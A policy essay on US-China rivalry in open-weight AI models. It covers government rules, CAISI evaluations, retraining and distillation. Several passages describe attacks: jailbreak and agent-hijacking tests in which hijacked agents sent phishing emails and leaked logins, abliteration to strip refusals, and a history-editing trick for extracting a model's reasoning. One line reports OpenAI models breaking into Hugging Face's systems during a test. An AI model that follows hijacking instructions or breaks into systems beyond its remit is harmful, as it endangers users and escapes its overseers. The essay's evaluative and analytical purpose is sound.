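Critics object that talk of a race with China mainly protects the AI industry from rules it dislikes. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, warned that companies were using the idea of an arms race with China to argue against antitrust and privacy measures. The objection fits the Action Plan well, since the plan opens by comparing AI with the space race and asks agencies to remove regulations that hinder AI and to review the FTC's earlier cases. Rules that slow AI development are hard to defend in Washington if every delay helps China.

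Defenders of open models can reply that the rivalry is real whatever the companies' motives are. The download figures do not come from lobbyists, and Chinese models would stay online even if the US banned publishing weights. This is a strong argument against restricting ordinary open releases, because a country that acted alone would lose users and gain little safety, at least while Chinese models of the same quality are available.

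The reply is much weaker against other kinds of regulation. A rule that makes banks test their lending systems for discrimination would apply to Qwen and Llama alike, so it would give neither country an advantage. Since 2023, China has itself required AI companies to pass security assessments and register their algorithms if they offer chatbots or similar services to the Chinese public. These rules apply to services more than to published weights, but they have not stopped Chinese developers from taking the lead in open models.

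NTIA's report is the best evidence that the argument about rivalry with China can be separated from the case for less regulation. It made much the same argument about rivalry as the Action Plan but still recommended monitoring, audits and keeping the power to restrict models. Appeals to competition with China can also support more regulation. In 2026 officials used them to argue for limiting Chinese models in the United States, and American companies that relied on those models opposed the limits.

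## American values as a property of a model

A country may gain little control over the people who use its popular open models, but it might still benefit if the models carried its values abroad. The Action Plan seems to assume this when it calls for leading open models "founded on American values", but it does not define the phrase.

The phrase "American values" could refer to a model's answers, including which subjects it refuses to discuss and how it presents disputed ones. It could also mean that the model's developer answers legally only to the American government. Or it could mean that the United States gains influence when people elsewhere use the model.

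A model can fit some of these meanings but not others. Suppose a foreign company fine-tunes OpenAI's gpt-oss so that it refuses to criticise the local government. An American company made the original, and the new version adds to the count of models derived from American ones, but few people would say its answers express American values.

### Democratic values before 2025

The idea that AI could carry a country's values was familiar in Congress under Biden. At a Senate hearing on AI oversight in May 2023, the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons complained that China was insisting its AI reinforce Communist Party values. He wanted to promote AI that "reinforces and strengthens open markets, open societies, and democracy".

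In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed the hearings and called this way of thinking "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. Leach criticises it because it helps companies present regulation as un-American. Rijul Gupta, who ran DeepMedia, contrasted America's market-driven approach to technology with Europe's rights-based approach and China's state-directed one. He warned the senators against adopting Chinese rules.

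Coons was talking about AI in general, and his argument did not necessarily favour open models. A few weeks later Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearings, and the Republican Josh Hawley wrote to Meta questioning how it had let its LLaMA model spread online. Advocates of openness were the ones who tied the argument to open models. In November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that the whole democratic world would benefit if American open models did better than Chinese ones. Clegg and Coons were mostly concerned with influence, and neither described how to check a particular model for democratic values.

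Industry kept using the democratic wording after the change of administration. In February 2026 OpenAI sent a House committee a memo called "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", which Mahmood cited in written testimony that April. In the memo, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation.

### Free speech and the order against "woke" AI

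The Action Plan defined these values more specifically. In AGORA's copy, the section just before the passage on open models says that developers must build AI with freedom of speech in mind. The plan also says that AI the government buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". Free speech had already come up in the hearings, where Blumenthal called AI "a form of expression". But Coons had contrasted American AI with Chinese AI, while the plan's new complaint about social engineering was largely about American products.

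The order on ideological bias that President Trump signed alongside the Plan is Executive Order 14319, printed in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
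- **Ideological neutrality:** models must not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order gives examples of the problem without naming companies. One is a model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers in pictures, much as Google's Gemini did in early 2024. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), Trump said at the signing that neither Americans nor other countries wanted "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. He was hinting that neutral models would also sell better abroad.

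The neutrality principle is in tension with the call for models founded on American values. A model trained to favour democracy and open markets, which Coons would have liked, might break the rule because preferring open markets is an ideological judgement. The administration presumably considers free speech and accuracy neutral, but the order gives no method for distinguishing values from dogma.

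The order applies only to federal purchases and says the government should be "hesitant" to regulate how private models behave. Anyone can still publish an open model with any political slant.

In December 2025, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* to write the two principles into new contracts for language models. Vendors must supply basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model. Agencies can also ask whether any training took place abroad, whether anyone changed the model to comply with a foreign government's rules, and whether the vendor has altered another company's model. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

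A footnote exempts models that agencies acquire under a free, open-source licence. Agencies should still check these models against the principles before using them, but they can decide how. The footnote also encourages agencies to keep using open-source products, citing a 2016 Obama-era memorandum. The questions about foreign training and foreign rules matter more when an American vendor sells a product built on a model such as Qwen. The vendor may not know the answers, and Vought acknowledged that agencies can generally learn more from sources close to the original developer.

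The government therefore has a values test for the models it buys, and the Action Plan ordered another for Chinese models. Neither the order nor the guidance sets a test for the American open models that the administration hopes the rest of the world will adopt.

### Defining an American model by its developer

Federal contract rules have come closer to defining an American model, mainly by the company behind it. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, proposed that its contractors use only American AI. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), the draft rule, defined this as AI "developed and produced in the United States". It also banned components from foreign developers, which the law firm Jenner & Block took to include parts of foreign open-source models. Under that rule, a contractor could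 not have used Qwen, even a version that an American company had thoroughly retrained.

Contractors objected, and GSA softened the ban in June. Under the second draft, described in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), contractors would have to "maximize" their use of models developed, managed and operated by US-incorporated companies that are subject to US law and free of foreign control. Contractors could use incidental open-source components from abroad if these posed no security risk. The draft kept the two principles from Trump's order as a separate requirement but dropped an earlier reference to DEI.

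The revised clause still drew objections. It required contractors to pass obligations along the whole supply chain, even to companies outside the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called this unworkable for open-weight developers. A company that publishes weights may have no contract with the people who download them. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued the clause at the start of October, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), and it took effect on 19 October with some of the changes that industry had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

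There are good reasons to care which law a developer must obey. In 2023 the Chinese government directed AI companies to teach their models "core socialist values", The Washington Times (2025) reported. GSA also asked commenters whether its June draft dealt with the risk that someone could later covertly change a foreign-controlled model.

That worry applies mostly to models that a company runs as a service. Chinese law shaped DeepSeek's models during training and will shape the next version, but it cannot alter copies that people have already downloaded. Likewise, American law does not continue to protect a user of gpt-oss in another country. A buyer can therefore infer less from the developer's legal position about an open model than about a closed one, and would learn more by testing the model's answers.

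### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The Action Plan assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test leading Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. CAISI is the Commerce Department's AI testing body and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

CAISI published its first such evaluation on 30 September 2025. It tested DeepSeek's R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. The American comparison models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by CAISI with universities and other agencies. According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own machines. The results therefore describe the open models without any filters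 that DeepSeek's app might add.

The censorship test had 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI counted how often the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading party narratives. The other two relevant tests covered security risks, jailbreaking and agent hijacking. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model complies when it would normally refuse. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that will be read by a model acting for a user, for example one that handles email. The test measures how often the model follows those instructions.

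| Subject | What CAISI found |
|---|---|
| Party narratives | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many as the American models |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, the American models with 8% |
| Agent hijacking | Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models |
| Performance | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best |
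| Cost | One American model cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025 |

These security figures are for R1-0528, which CAISI considered the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Daily Security Review reported that agents built on V3.1 sent the phishing emails in 48% of attempts.

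Ticong reported that V3.1 repeated party lines in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. Those rates are lower than "four times as many" might suggest, though still troubling for a model that people might use to learn about Taiwan. Most answers did not repeat the party's line, even though the questions were chosen for their sensitivity.

The evaluation also provides little evidence about American values. CAISI tested for Chinese propaganda, but its summary includes no comparable test for American official narratives or for the bias that Trump's order condemns. The evaluation can show that GPT-5 repeats less Chinese propaganda than DeepSeek does, but not that GPT-5 is objective. The jailbreaking and hijacking results measure security, not values in any of the three senses. Three of the four American models were also closed, and the summary does not report separate censorship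 or security results for gpt-oss, the open one.

CAISI had tested models from one Chinese company, but Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, said that its report showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

### Other tests of Chinese models

In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot. CAISI used a larger set of questions and calculated the average share of party talking points that a model's answers agreed with. The scores are not comparable with those in the earlier report. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, but 7% in English and less in Spanish and Arabic. These results suggest that a model's behaviour in Chinese is a poor guide to what most people abroad would see.

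Other researchers found that switching languages made little difference. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Questions in English, French and Japanese produced almost the same refusals and official positions as questions in Mandarin. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, July 2025) reported that five Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time when asked in English or Mandarin about false claims that Beijing promotes.

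Part of the difference may arise because CAISI runs downloaded weights, while a company's chatbot can have extra filters on top of the model. The questions also differed, and a test made up of known falsehoods will produce a high failure rate. For someone deciding whether to download a Chinese model, CAISI's figures are more relevant than results from an app.

Counting refusals and slogans can miss subtler effects. In an Estonian study described by CEPA, DeepSeek was asked about atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha. It mentioned international concern only vaguely, then added unprompted that China had consistently supported peace and dialogue.

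CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in June 2026 that Chinese models' agreement with the party was deepening with every release. CAISI's results do not clearly support this, since Kimi was about as censored in Chinese as the older R1-0528 and less censored in English. CAISI's more recent work does not settle the matter. Its 2026 tests of DeepSeek V4 covered five domains, from cyber to mathematics, but not censorship. CAISI's July *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also did not cover censorship and concentrated on capabilities, security and safeguards against misuse.

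The July assessment weakened one of the earlier criticisms. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, although tailored attacks worked better on it than on closed American models. DeepSeek's poor hijacking results in 2025 probably had more to do with how it trained its models than with their country of origin.

American models also show Chinese influence. Osmonbekov (2026) reported on a study in *Nature* which found that Chinese state media gets into the text used to train AI. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. This does not require any intent on the part of OpenAI or Anthropic, because a model trained on a lot of Chinese text will pick up what the Chinese government puts there.

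### R1 1776

In February 2025, five months before the Action Plan, the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to remove Chinese censorship. It named the model R1 1776, after the year of American independence.

According to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, Perplexity's experts listed about 300 topics that the party censors and used the list to build software that recognises questions about them in several languages. Perplexity then trained the model further to answer such questions. In an example from eWeek, the researchers asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to the island, while R1 1776 gave a detailed analysis that included possible Chinese retaliation against American firms.

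Perplexity's model page for *R1 1776* describes a test with more than 1,000 examples, in which human annotators and AI judges checked whether the model's answers were evasive or sanitised. Perplexity also reported that the new model was as good as the original at mathematics and reasoning.

Whether R1 1776 is an American model depends on the criterion. Its answers are much closer to the Action Plan's goals than the original model's were. But a Chinese company did most of the training, and GSA's first draft would have excluded it from federal contracts. As a derivative of a Chinese model, it also adds to China's total by the usual measure of influence.

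The case creates a problem for the Plan's argument, because it is hard to argue that American values will last in open weights while Chinese values can easily be removed. If an American company can train Chinese values out of a model, a foreign company or government can do the same to American ones. American origin then gives little lasting assurance about what people abroad will read, and Chinese origin is less of a threat to anyone willing to retrain the model. If retraining does not work, Chinese models are more dangerous and American ones more valuable.

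Retraining appears to work well for removing refusals but less well for removing slant. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, distinguishes censorship, which withholds information, from the Chinese Communist Party's practice of "guidance", which selects and arranges what people are told. It describes tests of "abliterated" versions of DeepSeek, which developers had altered to remove the model's tendency to refuse. These versions answered the forbidden questions, but often in ways that still guided the reader towards official views. The researchers also tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of guidance.

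This makes sense given how the methods work. Abliteration finds the pattern of activity inside a model that accompanies refusals and suppresses it, but doesn't change what the model has learned about Tibet or Taiwan. Perplexity went further by training the model to give new answers, but it started from a list of topics, and Colville and colleagues found guidance on subjects as broad as religion, culture and China's reputation. A test built around known censored topics could miss much of that guidance. But "completely free" is a demanding standard, and the *Nature* study suggests that some American models would not meet it in Chinese.

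Political training may also have unexpected effects. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that R1 wrote insecure code in 19% of cases under normal conditions, and more often when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. A company that retrained the model to discuss Tibet freely might never check the model's code for this problem.

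Adding restrictions to an open model may be easier than removing a slant. Colville and colleagues cite cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates where local developers adapted Chinese models to censor human rights content or to promote narrower definitions of rights. Nothing would prevent them from doing the same with an American model. Some of the model's original slant might remain, but discussion of a government's failings would be among the first things they removed. This seriously weakens the Plan's argument, because free speech is the value it emphasises most.

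Defenders of the argument can reply that most people never retrain a model but use it as it comes, often inside somebody else's product, so the developer's choices reach far more people than any altered version does. R1 1776 had 57,030 downloads in one month, according to Perplexity's page, which is a respectable number for such a large model. But anyone who uses DeepSeek through the company's own service still gets DeepSeek's defaults. People may not know they are using a Chinese model, because the licences do not require companies to disclose which model they built on, as Colville and colleagues note.

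This reply is persuasive for general chatbots, and it offers a reasonable case for the Plan's aim of making good American models widely available. It matters less for a company that uses Qwen to sort invoices, apart from hidden effects like the one CrowdStrike found. An American lab also has only partial control over its model's defaults, because a broadcaster or ministry that builds a chatbot on the model can change its answers before the public sees them.

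## Chinese open models and the case for restricting them

Officials who do not trust a retrained Chinese model can take the simpler step of keeping Chinese models out of the United States. The rivalry argument supports this. If a country gains when others use its models, as the Action Plan assumed, it also loses something when its own companies build on a rival's. The same premise can therefore support both publishing gpt-oss and barring Qwen.

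The older arguments for open models also apply to Chinese ones. A start-up that wants to run a cheap model on its own servers gets much the same benefit from a Chinese model, and Chinese models put the same pressure on OpenAI's prices. A ban would take away the start-up's option and ease the pressure on OpenAI. People who agreed about open models in general could therefore disagree sharply about Chinese ones, as people inside the Trump administration did.

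### Four measures that failed in 2025

Sources close to the administration told Axios in July 2026 that officials had weighed four ways to limit Chinese models the year before.

| Measure | Who considered it | What it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List designations | Commerce Department | Put several Chinese AI labs on the list of foreign organisations with which US firms may trade only under licence |
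| Security advisory | National Security Agency and Office of the National Cyber Director | Warn companies about Chinese labs, to discourage them from using the models |
| Order on hosting | White House | Let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and took liability for breaches |
| Supply-chain rules | Commerce Department | Use existing powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models |

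Officials who worried that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. Axios named Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, as a key voice among them. The Commerce Department circulated its draft supply-chain rules in the summer of 2025, when the Action Plan praised open models for freeing start-ups from closed providers. Taking away the open models that many start-ups were using would have been awkward alongside that praise.

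In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley went further and introduced a bill to ban the import and export of all AI models, including open ones, between the United States and China, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy. The bill did not become law.

The four measures would have had very different effects. Axios wrote that an Entity List designation would effectively cut off American access without a licence. That looks overstated, because Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai's GLM models, is already on the list and American companies still use GLM. The list mainly restricts exports to a company rather than downloads from it. The hosting order might have limited access more. Nobody can guarantee that any large language model is secure, so a cloud company facing liability for any breach would probably have stopped offering the Chinese ones.

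### Kimi K3 reopens the question

By July 2026 Krishnan had left the White House, and officials who put national security first had become more vocal. On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) listed three independent rankings that placed K3 third, second and, for building web pages, first. Moonshot said that K3 still trailed the most powerful closed models. But K3 was much cheaper than American models of similar quality, which gave American companies a reason to switch.

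The export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models had recently given them another reason. The order of 12 June covered only foreign users, but Anthropic could not check each user's nationality and switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Lawfare reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that any company could run on its own hardware, in any country. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, but the order gave the company this selling point.

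K3's skill at coding raised fears that it would also be good at hacking. On 23 July, four days before the weights came out, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which used two main tests.

The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards turning each into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The best models achieved it for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

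The second test uses a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Breaking into it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

K3 appeared to be well behind, and the administration's critics could use that against a ban. The evaluators called the results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and the simulated network had no defenders and included a deliberate way in. They still concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once someone had given it initial access.

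The gap is also smaller in practice than in the scores. The evaluators measured the American models' full ability by switching off their safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger closed model that refuses.

These results don't depend on K3 being Chinese, however, since an American open-weight model with the same skills would be equally useful to a hacker. The evaluation is a reason to test all capable models before release, but it gives little support to a rule based on the developer's nationality.

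### The line between distillation and theft

The administration objected to K3 for a different reason. In the week after its announcement, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable. He wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem", but that "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" aimed at stealing American technology was unacceptable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and two other senior officials made similar accusations of theft. Bessent added that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for attacks of this kind.

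DeepSeek's smaller R1 models are an example of permitted distillation, in which a company trains a cheap model to imitate an expensive one that it owns or has permission to copy. Axios described the prohibited kind as a company opening fraudulent accounts, hiding where its requests come from or breaking the terms of service, and collecting a model's answers on an industrial scale to train a competitor.

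This distinction let officials object to how a company had made its model without objecting to its decision to publish it. They could praise open weights from Nvidia and threaten Moonshot in the same week without contradicting themselves. Because any penalty would fall on one company, they would not need a general rule on open weights that might also restrict American developers. The distinction also had wide support. The July industry letter asked for targeted action against unlawful copying, and Anthropic, which did not sign it, wanted the same.

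The accusation against Moonshot itself is less well supported. Kratsios wrote that the company had built a sophisticated internal platform for distilling American models, but Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had come out too late to have had much influence as a teacher model. Uren noted that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain K3's performance. Ball's doubt deserves some weight because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and would look better if Moonshot had simply copied.

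These doubts are about how much Fable contributed to K3. Moonshot could have collected Fable's answers on a large scale, broken Anthropic's terms, and still gained little from it. The administration's charge would then be true, but it would not explain why a Chinese company had come so close to the American labs.

Distillation is also a poor test for most of the worries about Chinese models. A model can repeat party propaganda or write insecure code whether or not its developer distilled anything, and a Chinese lab that trained its model honestly would escape the charge. *Regulate, Don't Ban* argues that if the complaint is theft, Anthropic should take it to the International Trade Commission. The commission can block imports of infringing goods after hearing both sides, whereas national security powers require much less proof.

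OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman called distillation "definitely a technical issue", and Anthropic has treated it partly as one. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes new defences that Anthropic introduced in October. One stops users from editing the history of a conversation, a trick that can help them extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic can use such defences without a ruling on whether anyone has stolen from it.

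### From sanctions to disclosure

The July threats came close to becoming policy. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spent weeks debating sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The newspaper reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against the restrictions. The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive.

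Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money. Diplomacy also mattered. People in the industry expected no tough measures before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, and none came.

The measures that followed were narrower. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies over an older case. The companies had links to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, according to the Associated Press report *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). Zhou found that, as of mid-October, no Chinese developer had been added to the Entity List over distillation.

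The US government also told its civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry protested on 20 October that this stretched the idea of national security too far, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The order applies only to the government's own use, so private companies can still choose Chinese AI. Reuters had found a month earlier that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

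In November officials were considering a way to influence private companies without banning the models. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed making American firms that use Chinese models say so on their websites. Reuters, whose report AsiaOne published as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), called this a "name and shame" campaign and could not tell whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule. No rule seems to have followed by early December.

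The plan resembles the 2025 security advisory because both depend on embarrassment. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, supports it. He and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the homeland security committee, had already sent letters to Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, asking about their use of Chinese AI.

A useful label would be hard to write because companies use Chinese models in such different ways. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Qwen, but said that it uses only a few Chinese models, all open-source and hosted by American providers that keep its data separate. Thomson Reuters uses a version of Qwen that it has "substantially retrained" and runs on its own machines. Cursor's Composer 2 is a new model built on a version of Kimi. All three companies might have to post the same notice as one that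 sends its customers' messages to a server in China, although the risks are very different.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that labels would mean nothing without thorough public test results. Its author, who favours restrictions, formerly led AI diplomacy at the State Department. The argument seems right, because a customer who learns only that a chatbot is partly Chinese has no basis for judging the model beyond its origin. Disclosure would still help, since people often do not know which model is answering them, and it would be odd to defend open weights as transparent while hiding who made them.

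### Whether a ban would work

The usual objection to a ban is that nobody could enforce it. A new law would not delete the copies people have already downloaded, and a company can run Kimi on its own servers without telling anyone. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* accepts this objection and proposes acting instead on cloud providers, coding platforms and sellers of business software, through which most companies get their models. A government can supervise a few dozen large hosts far more easily than millions of private machines.

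K3's licence would make it easier to keep the model off American servers. A company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it offers K3 commercially. If Washington sanctioned Moonshot, large American hosts would probably be unable to sign. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has a permissive licence that requires no such agreement, so the same sanctions would do less to keep it off American servers. The effectiveness of a ban would depend partly on licence terms that Chinese companies had written.

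In a July post for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised a more basic objection. He has two main fears about advanced AI. One is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. That could happen whether or not American businesses use Chinese models, and even if nobody publishes them. The most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. The other is that someone will use a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack. A ban would not help there either, he wrote, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

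This argument is persuasive about deliberate misuse, because a ban that forced Airbnb to stop using Kimi would not stop a criminal gang from using it. Amodei was also arguing against his company's commercial interest, since he accepted that a ban would protect American labs from competition. But his alternatives would still hurt Chinese rivals. He wants tighter chip controls, a crackdown on industrial distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Anthropic could therefore have sought restrictions, as the Times reported, and still never have sought a ban, as Amodei stated.

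But his argument misses the best case for restrictions, which is that Chinese models could harm the legitimate businesses that use them. A bank might adopt a Chinese model in good faith and get code with hidden weaknesses. A publisher might spread Beijing's account of Taiwan without noticing. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that hosts do little to prevent this. Microsoft says in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly, which include Chinese open-weight models, and that it leaves the assessment to customers. Some officials also fear that Beijing wants American companies to become dependent on Chinese AI.

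Supporters of restriction have two legal precedents. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it barred certain Chinese technology from internet-connected cars. The Kaspersky ban is a good precedent for restricting DeepSeek's app, which sends data to a foreign company that can change the service at any time, but a weaker one for restricting downloaded weights. Antivirus software needs regular updates from its maker and deep access to the user's computer, whereas a model file on an American server receives nothing from China and sends nothing back. Any flaws in the file were there when it was released, and testers can look for them.

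A ban would hurt companies that use these models for ordinary work. Chinese models were the three most used on the OpenRouter gateway in October 2026, mostly because they are cheap and good enough. Sometimes they are also the only models that will perform a task. When OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware instead.

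*Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that Chinese models are displacing American open-weight developers, and a protected home market might help those developers raise money. It would not help them abroad, where most of the contest over standards takes place. In June, for instance, Rio de Janeiro's city government built its own open model on Qwen and published it, and an American ban would not have changed that choice.

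A limited restriction is easier to defend than a general one. A hidden flaw could do serious damage in defence systems, power grids and government networks, and their operators can usually afford an alternative. For a hotel chain's chatbot, a ban would cost more than it could plausibly save. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* warns that code moves between sectors, and a program that a start-up writes with Kimi may indeed end up with a military contractor. But the contractor can test code before using it, wherever it came from.

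The government has also been slow to publish the evidence needed to support a wider ban. CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months, according to the former State Department official. By contrast, the joint work on K3 was published a week after it was announced.

### If China closes its models

Beijing may restrict Chinese open models before Washington does. Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and that the options included a bar on public release. Nine days later, the day after K3's announcement, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but also called for monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*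 (2026) argues that openness and security will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier.

On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would not cover access through apps, websites and APIs, or technology that developers have already made public, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement.

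A large model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No getting away now: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"):

- training it took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

K3 is over the second limit, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, ranks in the top ten. Both are exempt because their weights are already public. Their successors will not be exempt before release, so the rules appear to leave Beijing to decide on every new model good enough to compete with the American labs. The small Qwen models that account for most Chinese downloads would probably stay below all three limits.

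A licence requirement still allows for approval, and most observers have not read it as a refusal. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the supply, but was not doing so. An analysis in Tech Policy Press doubted that fear of dissidents would cause a crackdown, because the authorities already control the Chinese internet closely. Uren thought misuse was a more likely cause, because the Chinese government would not be comfortable for long with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in the same month as the draft, saw a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open models and linked it to AI sovereignty, a country's ability to control the AI it depends on.

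Open weights only partly protect that ability, because a government or company that has built on Kimi K3 has no right to the next version. Without it, the government or company would have a model that was well behind within a year or so, and would have to pay a closed provider or find another open developer.

American policy may slow the release of new Chinese open models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects that to become a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Cutting off that access would limit Chinese models more than a disclosure rule would, and American companies could keep the models they already have.

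If Chinese developers stopped releasing open models, the American case for open weights would change in two opposite ways. Start-ups and governments that now use Kimi or DeepSeek would need a replacement, which would give American developers a large opportunity. Nvidia, Reflection AI and Meta all publish open models. If the aim is to make American models the standard, that would be the best time to release good ones.

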